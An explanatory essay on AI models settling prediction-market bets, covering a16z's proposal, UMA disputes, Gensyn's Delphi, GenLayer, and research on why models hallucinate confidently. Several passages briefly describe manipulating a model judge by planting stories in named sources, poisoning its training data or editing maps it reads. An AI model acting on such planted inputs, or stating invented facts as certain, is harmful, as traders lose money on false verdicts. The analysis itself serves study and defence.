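# Hallucination and confident error in language models that decide factual outcomes

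## The case for letting a model give the final verdict

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on questions such as whether a war will end by a certain date. A YES contract typically pays $1 if the event happens, and a NO contract pays $1 if it doesn't. Before anyone gets paid, an adjudicator has to give a verdict on what happened. The adjudicator follows the resolution criteria, the written rules that say what counts as YES or NO, and settlement is the payment of money according to the verdict. Adjudicators have usually been people, but some platforms now use a language model, an AI system that generates text. Such models can state false facts with confidence, and a wrong verdict that carries no sign of doubt may send money to the wrong side before anyone checks it.

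The case for making a model's verdict final rests largely on the faults of the people who decide outcomes now. Polymarket is a prediction market that runs on a blockchain, a shared digital record that many computers maintain. It relies on UMA, an optimistic oracle. An oracle reports real-world outcomes to a market, and an optimistic one accepts a proposed outcome unless someone disputes it. Holders of the UMA token vote on disputes, and nothing stops them from betting on the questions they decide, whereas a language model has no bets. A model also costs little per ruling, and a market's creator can name it before anyone trades. Supporters conclude that the model's verdict should trigger settlement directly, and that people should only choose the model and write its instructions.

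### The a16z crypto proposal

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford who works with the research lab of the venture capital firm a16z, set out the scheme in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. It runs as follows:

1. Whoever creates a contract writes the resolution criteria in ordinary language. They also specify the exact model, by a timestamped version, and the exact prompt it will receive.
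2. The blockchain stores a cryptographic commitment to that specification, so anyone can detect a later substitution.
3. Traders read the specification before they bet, including the list of sources the model may consult. Anyone who dislikes it stays out.
4. When the contract ends, the named model runs with the stored prompt, consults the sources and returns a verdict. The verdict decides who gets paid.

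Hall argues that manipulation becomes harder because nobody can edit the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, once they are fixed. An attacker has to corrupt the sources the model reads or plant material in its training data long beforehand, and Hall considers both costlier and less certain than bribing a voter. The process is also transparent. Traders see the whole mechanism before they bet, so nobody changes the rules midway or strikes a deal in private. As for neutrality, the model has biases, but they do not shift with the interests of whoever is ruling on the question.

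Scale is the other attraction. The financial newsletter Market Briefs counts 230 Polymarket contracts that went to a UMA ruling in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier. UMA's own bot, OOTruthBot, costs roughly half a cent per ruling and is about 90% accurate, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). Gensyn, an AI infrastructure company that runs its own market settled by a model, argues in *Building Delphi* that human committees are slow, expensive and open to capture, and that UMA-style staking ties up too much capital to suit small markets.

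Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* defines neutrality precisely. Y is the true outcome, Ŷ is the reported one, W is the state of the world, and θ is the state of the market (who holds which bets and how much money is on each side). A report is "credibly neutral" if a person who already knows Y and W learns nothing more about Ŷ from θ. People who propose outcomes to UMA fail this test because they can see the bets before they answer. Gensyn points out that a potato passes it, so neutrality is of little use without accuracy.

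A model that searches the web may not be neutral either. It may find the market's own price, or posts that traders wrote to sway it, and θ can then influence the verdict through the evidence. Gensyn therefore claims only to approximate neutrality. It also lets token holders overturn the model's verdict by a supermajority vote, with the required majority depending on the model's error rate.

Hall also concedes that a model may misread an article, invent a fact or apply the criteria inconsistently, and that someone could plant a story in a minor outlet named in the prompt. He adds that if every creator picks a different model and prompt, traders cannot easily compare contracts, and money spreads thinly across them. He would begin with low-stakes contracts and leave people to decide which models to trust and what to do when one gives an obviously wrong answer. On error, he argues that the model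 "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable," because traders who know its tendencies can allow for them when they price a contract.

That reply fits poorly with his own complaint that bad settlement makes prices mix the chance of the event with guesses about how the adjudicator will rule. Pricing in a model's errors produces the same mixture. Suppose an event has probability p, and the model gets the outcome wrong with probability e whether or not the event happens. A YES contract that pays $1 is then worth p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. If e is 5%, a contract on an event with a 70% chance trades at 68 cents, close to the event's probability. A contract on an event with a 2% chance trades at 6.8 cents, more than three times the event's probability. Traders can also allow only for tendencies they can detect in advance. They can look for these by running the committed prompt on made-up evidence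 before they bet, which they can't do with a committee, but this won't warn them of a fact the model invents on one particular question.

Some of the failures Hall lists support his case better than others. One contract, on when a US government shutdown would end, paid out according to the Office of Personnel Management's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, the site changed on the 13th, and traders who had picked the 12th lost. A model told to follow that website would have ruled the same way. In a $6 million market on Venezuela's presidential election, the government declared one winner and observers alleged fraud, and it was unclear whether official information or credible reporting should decide the outcome. Gensyn recommends addressing that kind of ambiguity with more precise contracts and leaving the oracle unchanged. The neutrality argument best fits the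 market on whether President Zelensky would wear a suit, where UMA's voters changed a YES to a NO although several news outlets had described his clothes as a suit.

### Who votes in UMA disputes

In April 2026 Garrick Wilhelm bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not reach a cease-fire. Israel then made a truce with the Lebanese government, some traders argued that this counted, and the decision passed to UMA's token holders. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported his case and found that most of the voters are anonymous and that votes are weighted by the number of tokens behind them.

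Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, reports that the newspaper's analysis of blockchain data linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. The ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes. Market Briefs puts the number of disputes with an interested voter at more than 300 in a year. According to Gensyn, nine wallets control nearly half of all voting power and were on the winning side of nearly every dispute they entered.

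These figures are stronger evidence that voters could manipulate outcomes than that they have done so. A single voter with a financial stake but few tokens doesn't change the result, and a wallet that nearly always wins may be steering the votes or may be reading the rules correctly. Devor (2026), in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, also found voters with financial incentives that could affect their rulings. He opens with contracts worth some $12 million on whether Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March. Trump told reporters that he had, but Polymarket did not accept his statement as sufficient. In July 2026 a lawsuit alleged that Polymarket's process for establishing outcomes is open to manipulation, according to Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*.

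Some voters defend voting on contracts in which they hold positions. The group UMA.rocks removed a prominent member, known as Scout, over allegations of market manipulation. He admitted that he regularly voted on such contracts and told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest", as Chepkova relates. His defense has some basis, since the people who know a question well enough to rule on it are often the people who have traded it. The case for a model is strongest here, because a model can read up on a question without having bet on it.

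In a different defence, UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion, and that holders want their token to keep its value, which a manipulated system would destroy. UMA and Kleros, another service that settles disputes by token vote, both assume that voters will converge on the correct or fair answer. A legal critique on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) disputes this assumption. It argues that voters have nothing to converge on when the facts and rules supply no obvious answer, and that the dispute is often about what is fair. A model has the same problem, because it will still answer a question that has no agreed answer, but it has no stake in the outcome.

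### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025, traders on Polymarket had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Trump before April. Malwa (2025) reported in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* that the price of YES rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although nobody had confirmed a deal. Anyone could propose an outcome by staking a $750 bond. When traders challenged the YES outcome, a large token holder's votes helped keep it in place, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

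According to *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025), the votes came from the wallet BornTooLate.Eth, whose 1.3 million UMA tokens made it one of the five largest stakers. Polymarket conceded that the market had resolved against "the expectations of our users and our clarification", but refused refunds, saying this was not a "market failure". UMA's supporters denied that anyone had attacked the system.

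Other holders must have voted YES alongside the single holder who Gensyn says forced the result. That holder had roughly a quarter of the voting power, by the estimate in The Block's *Polymarket probes suspected private key compromise of internal top-up wallet on Polygon*, and a UMA vote needs half. The others may have agreed, followed a large wallet or expected it to win.

No one made much money either. The largest winner made just over $55,000 and the largest loser lost about $73,000, while a holding of 1.3 million tokens would have cost more than $2 million to build. The holder keeps the tokens after the vote, so an attack would not have cost the full $2 million, but such small winnings still make a planned fraud less likely. Supporters of model verdicts can fairly draw a simpler lesson from the case. People gave a false verdict on a question that anyone could have checked by looking for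 an agreement, and a model with ordinary web search and no stake in the outcome would probably have got it right.

### Delphi

Gensyn launched its own market, Delphi, on 22 April 2026. a16z crypto led a $43 million funding round for the company in 2023 and another of $16.7 million in October 2025, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026). a16z crypto also published Hall's argument, so it has money in a business that depends on that argument. Hall's article does not name Gensyn, and its disclaimer attributes the views to the individual, not the firm.

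Delphi is meant for niche questions that larger platforms would never list. A creator writes the question, chooses a model from a list and earns 1.5% of the trading volume once the market settles. At launch, only invited people could create markets, but anyone could trade. Each market runs on its own contract, which Gensyn cannot rewrite afterwards. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* describes the two ways a model's verdict can reach that contract.

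On the first path, the creator uses a model hosted by a large company, such as GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 or Claude 4.6. These models search the web for evidence themselves. Outsiders who repeat the run can't be sure of getting an identical result, so traders have to trust the creator and the model's provider.

On the second, the creator uses an open model inside Gensyn's Reproducible Execution Environment, or REE. The model has no internet access, so the creator looks up the data, such as a rainfall reading, appends it to the prompt and runs the whole text. REE then issues a receipt with the model's identity, the full prompt and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the computation. Anyone can rerun the receipt on their own machine and compare fingerprints. This option is slower and its models are less capable. Gensyn's *Create a Market* uses Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct as its example, a far smaller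 model than the hosted ones.

The creator of an "AI-settled" market still carries out several steps by hand. According to Gensyn's *Settling a Market*, the creator copies the prompt, runs it, pastes the output into a form and selects the outcome it indicates. Winners can then claim their money. A creator who does not do this within 24 hours of the close forfeits the money they put up to start the market, and all participants get refunds. These instructions are for the test network. *Building Delphi*, which Gensyn wrote once the market was live on its main network, describes the same two paths and adds a hosted form of REE, which infrastructure providers run for the creator.

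Delphi therefore brings back part of the problem it is meant to solve. According to Gensyn, the creator of a market keeps a position in it and often profits from it. On the reproducible path, the creator also supplies all the evidence, so the verdict may depend on someone with a stake in the outcome even though the model has none. Traders can at least see the model, the prompt and the named sources before they bet, and the output afterwards, so a creator who cheats leaves a public record of it.

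### GenLayer

GenLayer, a blockchain that its developers call an "adjudication layer" for automated commerce, uses several models to decide each case. According to GenLayer's *Optimistic Consensus Mechanism*, the network draws five validators at random for each case and makes one of them the leader. Each validator is a computer connected to a language model that its operator chooses. The leader executes the contract, which may involve reading live web pages, and proposes a result. The others do the same work independently and submit encrypted votes, and the result is accepted if a majority agrees. Because different models word their answers differently, the network can accept answers that agree in meaning. If no majority forms, the network may mark the case "undetermined" or pass it to a new leader.

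Anyone can then appeal within a set period by posting a bond. According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, new validators join the original ones and first decide whether to reconsider the case. If they agree to, a new leader rules on it and the enlarged group votes. Each further appeal doubles the number of validators, until a majority forms or every validator has taken part. A successful appellant earns a reward, and an unsuccessful one may lose the bond. The result is irreversible after the last round. A news story, *AI-Powered Court System Is Coming to Crypto With GenLayer*, gives the example of a Polymarket dispute decided by five validators at first and eleven on appeal.

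GenLayer goes further than Gensyn's researchers by having no human panel at the top. It justifies this with Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majorities of independent judges. If each of five judges is right 90% of the time and they err independently, their majority is right 99.1% of the time, and a majority of eleven is right 99.97% of the time. But on hard questions, where each judge is usually wrong, larger panels are less accurate. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time with five judges and 25% with eleven, so an appeal to a larger panel makes a correct verdict less likely.

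Independence is also doubtful among models that learned from much the same text and read the same web page. Gensyn acknowledges that model errors are rarely uniform. Models tend to favor whichever framing sounds more confident, and they are less reliable in some domains and languages. GenLayer also gives up an advantage that Hall valued, because when each operator picks a model, traders cannot know in advance which models will judge their contract or price in those models' tendencies.

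### What a rerun can prove

Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects to Hall's proposal mainly because models' answers are not ordinarily reproducible. Two runs may differ even with the same model, prompt and settings. A graphics processor performs thousands of calculations at once, and the order in which they finish varies. Because the processor rounds as it goes, the order affects the total. A tiny difference can change which word the model chooses, and the rest of the answer depends on that word. On a close question, the losing side could run the committed prompt again and get the opposite verdict.

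Engineers have largely answered this objection. EigenAI, a system for repeatable model runs, reported identical output in all of 10,000 test runs, though it requires identical processors and slightly slower software. Gensyn's chief executive, Ben Fielding, told The Block that REE gives identical output across different hardware. EigenAI also gives independent verifiers a set period to repeat a run and challenge its result, and an operator whose result does not match loses money. A challenge succeeds only if the results differ, so a verifier cannot win one by showing that the verdict is false.

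Gensyn gives an example of the same limit in Delphi. A market asks whether oil will exceed $120. The creator finds a price of $107 and enters it, the model answers "No", and anyone can verify the run. If the creator had typed $127 by mistake, the model would have answered "Yes" and the receipt would still have passed verification.

False inputs have already decided real bets. 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that on 15 November 2025 someone edited a live map of the front in Ukraine to show a Russian advance on the city of Myrnohrad. The advance disappeared from the map after a Polymarket contract that relied on the map had resolved. A reproducible model that read the map while it showed the advance would have returned the false verdict, and would return it again whenever an auditor reran it on the stored data.

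A model can misread a case without being attacked. Suppose a model had ruled on Wilhelm's cease-fire bet, had treated the truce with Lebanon's government as a deal with Hezbollah, and had explained this confidently. If that reading is wrong, each rerun repeats it word for word. A thousand matching fingerprints show that nobody tampered with the computation, but they do not make the verdict more likely to be true. Repeatability even removes a possible warning, because answers that vary from run to run can be a sign that the model is unsure.

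Gensyn replies in *Building Delphi* that the model's failures become "legible" because a bad settlement can be traced to a specific prompt, model and run. On the reproducible path, anyone can inspect that run. Gensyn found on its test network that a vague prompt was the easiest way to get a wrong settlement, so it wrote templates for each subject area, with slots for definitions, sources, decision criteria and edge cases. A platform can learn much less from an anonymous token vote.

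The reply is weaker for a trader who lost money, because tracing an error to its prompt does not return the money, and Delphi's contracts cannot change after launch. The hosted path leaves less to trace because its record is text that the creator pasted in. Delphi publishes a settlement rate for each creator and recommends it to traders as a sign of reliability, but the rate counts markets settled on time, whether or not the verdicts were correct.

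## The case for letting people overrule the model

An alternative is to allow challenges to a model's verdict before any money is paid out. The model only proposes the verdict, and people decide the case if someone objects during a challenge window. UMA, the main advocate of this arrangement, describes it as "AI proposes and humans decide" in *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025).

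The argument starts from the fact that some questions are much harder to settle than others. Most have an obvious answer once the event is over, and a program can enter it cheaply at any hour. A few depend on how the question is worded, and a web search may not settle them. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that a market on a peace deal with Iran stalled in June 2026 because an interim agreement might not count as the "permanent" peace that the contract required. A model with the final say would have picked one reading within minutes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* bases its escalation scheme on the same division, with cheap automation for common cases and slow, expensive arbitration for rare disputes.

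The whole system can also be very accurate even if the model isn't. Suppose the model is wrong with probability e, people challenge a share d of its errors, and the voters then rule correctly. The chance of a wrong payout is e(1 − d). If the model is wrong 5% of the time and people challenge 90% of its errors, 0.5% of payouts are wrong. If they challenge only half, 2.5% are wrong. The case for human override therefore depends heavily on the share of errors people challenge.

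### UMA's AI proposer

In about mid-2024, an outside contributor built UMA's first attempt at an AI proposer, an agent that ran on a local machine, scraped web pages and proposed answers to Polymarket questions. It was right about 60% of the time. It often failed to find current information, its reasoning was unclear, and it was slow and hard to modify.

The Optimistic Truth Bot followed in March 2025. UMA (2025) describes its design in *Inside UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot*. The first version put one large question to Perplexity, an AI search service, and took the reply as the answer. Hallucinations, which are plausible statements that are false or unsupported by the evidence, got through. The bot also did badly on questions with an exact answer, such as Bitcoin's closing price. UMA then split the work among three parts:

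1. The router classifies each question as price, sports or general and sends it to a solver. If the classification is doubtful, it uses both solvers.
2. One solver, Code Runner, writes a short program that fetches a price or a score directly from a data provider. The other uses Perplexity to search the web, and a filter deletes every sentence that has no link.
3. The overseer checks the format and dates of the answer and looks for known patterns of hallucination. It also compares the answer with the market price, and rejects it if traders put the opposite outcome at 85% or more. A rejected answer goes back to the router with a hint, such as "missing citation".

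The bot can answer "Yes", "No", "50-50" or "Too Early". "Too Early" should mean that the event is unfinished or the evidence is not out yet. But the overseer also gives this answer as a form of abstention after four failed rounds, then waits five minutes and starts again. A reader who sees only the answer can't tell which meaning applies.

The link filter removes unsupported sentences, but a false sentence with a link still passes. The price check works only when traders are right. In the Ukraine minerals market, the price of YES reached 100% even though there was no deal, so the overseer would have rejected a NO verdict. The check also fails Gensyn's test of neutrality, because the state of the market affects the verdict.

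In posts from June and July 2025, UMA described the bot as an experiment that ran alongside human proposers. The bot published its recommendations on X, while people made the actual proposals. UMA hoped to connect the bot to the oracle once it became more accurate, but no later announcement shows that UMA has done so. Other programs already make proposals that settle markets, and UMA's documentation encourages people to automate their proposals.

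### What the 95% and 78% measure

*UMA's AI Experiment* (UMA, 2025) reports that the bot was about 78% accurate across more than 3,000 markets. Its accuracy rose to 95% when UMA counted only markets resolved as YES or NO, leaving out 50-50 splits and "Too Early" results.

Very few markets can actually have been too early to resolve. UMA says that people dispute fewer than 2% of proposals and that about 80% of those disputes concern timing, which comes to roughly 1.4% of proposals. Excluding so few cases could not raise accuracy from 78% to 95%. Even if the bot got every excluded case wrong, the exclusions would have to make up about 18% of the total, since 95% of the remaining 82% is 78%. Most of the excluded markets probably had an answer when the bot said "Too Early". This fits UMA's explanation, which attributes the gap to a design that avoids any statement the bot cannot defend.

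On that reading, out of every 100 markets, the bot got about 78 right, gave no firm answer on about 18, and gave a firm wrong answer on about four. A challenger would have to catch those four errors, because the bot did not flag them.

The bot was 99.3% accurate on sports and asset prices, where a program can fetch the result. On "mention markets", such as how many times Trump would say "steel mill" at a rally, it was 72% accurate even with the "Too Early" cases excluded. For these markets, it had to find the right video, obtain a transcript and count the words, and the transcripts were often poor.

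The test was also easier than the real job. The bot started work only after a person had proposed an answer, which signalled that evidence probably existed. By then the market price, which the overseer consulted, had probably moved toward that answer too. A bot that had to decide for itself when to start would have neither clue.

### How Polymarket resolves markets now

By late November 2026 Polymarket had deployed a second version of its contracts, in which a central contract collects results from approved "reporter" modules and passes them to each market. UMA owns the module that connects these markets to its oracle. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm, audited that module in July, and its account together with Polymarket's documentation gives the following procedure:

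1. Polymarket registers the question and its resolution criteria, and UMA's software opens a request for an answer.
2. A proposer submits an outcome with a bond, typically $750.
3. Anyone can dispute it within two hours by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, an authorized resolver makes the answer final.
4. A first dispute opens a new round of proposals. A second sends the question to UMA's token holders, who debate it for 24 to 48 hours and then vote for about 48. A disputed market takes four to six days in all.

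Token holders also vote on the first disputed proposal, but that vote settles only its own round and does not affect the market's result. If a request stalls at UMA, a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can enter the result. Markets on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall over a set period do not use this procedure. Instead, the contract compares average prices from Chainlink, a service that supplies data to blockchains.

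EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) describes a recent example, a market on activity in wallets linked to Bitcoin's creator. By 6 December, challengers had objected to two successive proposals to resolve it as YES.

Only approved addresses can propose outcomes in most Polymarket markets, according to Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist*, although Polymarket's own documentation says that anyone can. In August 2025 UMA's token holders approved a "managed" oracle that allows this restriction, as The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reports. Polymarket decides which markets use the list, and Risk Labs, the organization behind UMA, maintains it. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* requires at least five proposals in the past six months and accuracy above 95%. Newcomers can qualify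 by proposing outcomes in the unrestricted markets. Anyone can still dispute a proposal in either kind of market.

UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) explains why UMA limited who could propose answers. Beginners often proposed wrong or premature answers, and some people encouraged them to do so, then disputed the answers to collect part of the bond. The first list of approved proposers had 37 addresses, which had made 96% of recent proposals and were 99.7% accurate, compared with 85.8% for everyone else. By November the list had grown to 177 addresses, and UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reported 59% fewer incorrect proposals and 68% fewer disputes in the first month.

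### Why a wrong proposal may go unchallenged

The scheme that UMA complained about at least shows that people look for bad proposals when they can make money from it, but usually they can make little. According to Polymarket's *Resolution*, a successful challenger gains half of the proposer's bond, or $375, while an unsuccessful one loses $750. Someone with no bet on the market therefore profits on average from a dispute only if the proposal is more than two-thirds likely to be wrong, so they would let through a verdict they thought had an even chance of being false.

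But someone has to read the proposal first, and the list removed most of the reward for doing so by making proposals more accurate. Proposers who aren't on the list are wrong 14.2% of the time. At that rate, a checker who makes no mistakes and always catches errors before anyone else earns about $53 per proposal read. At the listed proposers' error rate of 0.3%, the same checker earns about $1.13.

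Nobody gains by checking work they expect to be honest, but if nobody checks, cheating pays. Computer scientists call this the verifier's dilemma. *opML* (2024) describes it in a system that runs machine-learning models and accepts their results unless someone challenges them. In the paper's model, a check costs C, catching a cheat earns R, and an uncaught cheat costs each checker L. A single checker is better off checking only when the chance of cheating exceeds C/(R + L). *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about systems that process blockchain transactions in batches and accept them unless someone objects. Its model also lets people challenge without checking and penalizes them if they are wrong.

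A model's mistakes make the dilemma worse in one respect, because its error rate doesn't rise when people stop checking. Someone who cheats on purpose will cheat more often when checking stops, until checking pays again. If a check takes $5 worth of someone's time and the reward for catching an error is $375, checking stops paying once fewer than 1.3% of proposals are wrong, and the model's remaining errors can then pass indefinitely.

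Traders who hold the losing side have a much stronger reason to check the verdict. A trader who would lose $10,000 to a wrong verdict gains on average by disputing it even if the chance of error is only about 7%. With $100 at stake, the chance must be at least 61%, and the trader must still post a $750 bond within two hours. Disputes therefore protect large markets fairly well, but not the small ones that supporters of automatic settlement most want to create.

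A trader also needs a reason to doubt the answer. The Optimistic Truth Bot's filter leaves a link on every sentence of a web-based answer, so its wrong answers look as well supported as its right ones. This may discourage readers from checking, though UMA does not report testing this in its posts. UMA's list of open questions includes how to get people to challenge an AI's wrong proposals.

### How often undisputed proposals are wrong

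No published study appears to have measured this, but researchers have counted disputes. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026), a census of Polymarket's blockchain records to the end of November 2025, found 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes, or about 1%. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) likewise finds that fewer than 1% of settled UMA markets were disputed. On the managed oracle, people disputed 144 of 55,132 first proposals, about 0.26%, compared with 2.6% on one of the older routes.

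Disputes could fall because proposals improved or because people checked them less. In UMA's own first-month figures, disputes fell more than incorrect proposals did, leaving about a fifth fewer disputes per incorrect proposal. This may be partly because people filed fewer frivolous disputes and partly because nobody caught some of the errors.

UMA's accuracy figures don't resolve this, because UMA does not say how it judges accuracy. If the test is agreement with the final settlement, every undisputed error counts as correct, and the list can include people whose mistakes went unnoticed. UMA also set its bot a human benchmark of 98.2%, which has the same problem because it is the share of assertions that nobody disputed. If one in 200 of the undisputed proposals in Nechepurenko's census were wrong, that would mean nearly 800 wrong settlements. Someone could estimate the true error rate by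 checking a random sample of undisputed proposals against the resolution criteria.

UMA replies that "incorrect proposals don't cause resolution errors", because disputes correct them. That is true only if every incorrect proposal draws a dispute. A wrong payout takes money from people who followed the question closely enough to bet on it, and in a large market they would probably complain.

Most of the disputes on record are also easy cases. UMA attributes more than 80% of them to proposals that came too early, and *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes more than half to proposals made before the specified time. A challenger can often spot these by checking the date. By UMA's count, challengers dispute whether the answer is true in only about 0.4% of proposals, so the record provides little evidence of how well they catch a plausible but false answer.

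One critic of the list, quoted by the Polymarket Guide, made a similar point in 2025, arguing that the problem was in checking proposals and that most listed addresses were bots anyway. Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist Address Standards* notes that bots sometimes propose wrong answers because of programming errors. It suggests keeping the list for routine questions such as sports scores and leaving contentious markets, such as those about wars, open to all proposers.

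Disputes can also fail, as one did in the Ukraine minerals market. Liu and colleagues propose to guard against this by paying voters to examine the evidence and letting anyone post a bond to send a suspect vote to a trusted reviewer. Voters who backed a wrong outcome would lose their stake, which would help compensate the traders they harmed. In a simulation on past Polymarket and UMA data, voters were paid at most about $120 per market in 99% of the markets the scheme accepted, under the middle assumption about the cost of checking. But the scheme still accepts any proposal that nobody challenges.

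Kalshi, Polymarket's main American rival, avoids that gap by settling markets without waiting for a challenger. According to Liu and colleagues, the company itself collects the evidence, interprets the rules and decides the outcome of every market. They say this approach can correct honest errors and prevent manipulation if traders can trust the operator. They also rate it the least efficient, because the operator has to attend to every market, including the thousands with an obvious answer.

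## Why models state false facts with confidence

People dispute a verdict only if something makes them doubt it, and language models often state false answers as firmly as true ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

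One explanation traces confident false statements to the two stages of a model's training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, which produces a base model that can continue almost any passage. In post-training, developers use examples and rewards to turn the base model into an assistant. On this account, pretraining makes false statements likely, and post-training often fails to replace them with "I don't know".

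### Facts with no pattern

Models do repeat errors from their training text. But Kalai and colleagues show that a base model would produce falsehoods even if the text contained no errors. Their proof compares writing a valid answer with judging whether an answer is valid:

1. Divide all plausible answers to a question into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E.
2. Set a test called "Is-It-Valid". Half of its items come from the training text and are valid. The other half are random errors.
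3. Use the base model as the judge. It accepts an answer if it gives that answer a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Otherwise it rejects the answer.
4. Compare the share of items it misjudges, err_IIV, with the share of its own output that is false, err.

The two are linked by this bound:

err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

The fraction |V|/|E| is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of answers the judge accepts in the training text and their share in the model's output. Pretraining keeps δ small. If the model gave the accepted answers too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, and training would make that change.

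Suppose people ask a base model for 1,000 birthdays. It has learned 800 of them and has no information about the other 200, so it gives every date a probability of 1/365 for those. Each person has 364 wrong dates, which puts the threshold at 1/364. The probabilities of the 200 true dates fall just below this threshold, so the judge rejects them all. It therefore misjudges 20% of the valid items and none of the errors, which makes err_IIV 10%. With δ at zero, the bound is 2 × 10% − 1/364, so at least 19.7% of the model's answers are false. The actual figure is 19.9%, because the model guesses an unknown birthday correctly about once in 365 tries.

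A model that said "I don't know" for the 200 would make no errors. The training text in the example always gives a date and this model often doesn't, so δ would rise to 20%, and the bound would then allow zero errors. A model that avoids errors therefore has to be badly calibrated in the narrow sense that δ measures. A model can abstain and still be well calibrated in the usual sense, which is that its stated confidence agrees with its accuracy.

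*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses a method of Alan Turing's to estimate how many facts a language model has no information about. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The model may well have memorized the birthdays it saw once, but their share indicates how many others it never saw.

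The full statement has correction terms. With sr for the share of facts seen once and N for the number of training examples, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays with sr at 20% and δ at zero, the minimum error rate is 18% with 100 million examples but only about 8% with one million, so the round figure of 20% applies to very large collections of text. The theory has some experimental support. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the work published in Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) cite a study by Miao and Kearns that largely corroborates the link between hallucination, facts seen once and calibration.

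Other errors come from weaknesses that better models can remove, although no model can work out a birthday it has never seen. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because it appears in the text many times, but they often invent the titles of books and articles, which also appear many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is simply worse than a database at storing titles. Models can also miscount letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, partly because models read text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out step by step, counts reliably.

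One follow-up, *Innovation* (2026), points to a limit of the 2024 framework, which doesn't define truth separately from the documents. A statement counts as a fact if it belongs to the body of text the training data comes from. By that definition, a model trained only on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it says something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it is true. This matters for settling bets because most markets concern events that happen after a model's training ends. The answer then isn't in the training text, so the model has to look it up, abstain or guess.

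Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable, but their positions are compatible because they define hallucination differently. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable "ground truth" on every input. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know" whenever an answer exists. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* replies that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. If abstaining is acceptable, a system can avoid all errors by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else.

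### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but the tests that developers use to compare models discourage it. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give it 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

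Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor a model that makes far more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and its GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini answered 76.8% incorrectly and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the questions.

The proposed remedy is to charge for errors. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer cost L points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right expects

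p − (1 − p)L

from answering. This is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve, which gives L = t/(1 − t).

At t = 0.9, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9. If a model is 95% sure, its expected score for answering is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer. At 90% the expected score is zero, and at 80% it is −1. On this scale, GPT-5-mini scores −171 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −671, though neither was told about a penalty. Both would have scored higher by never answering, which earns 0.

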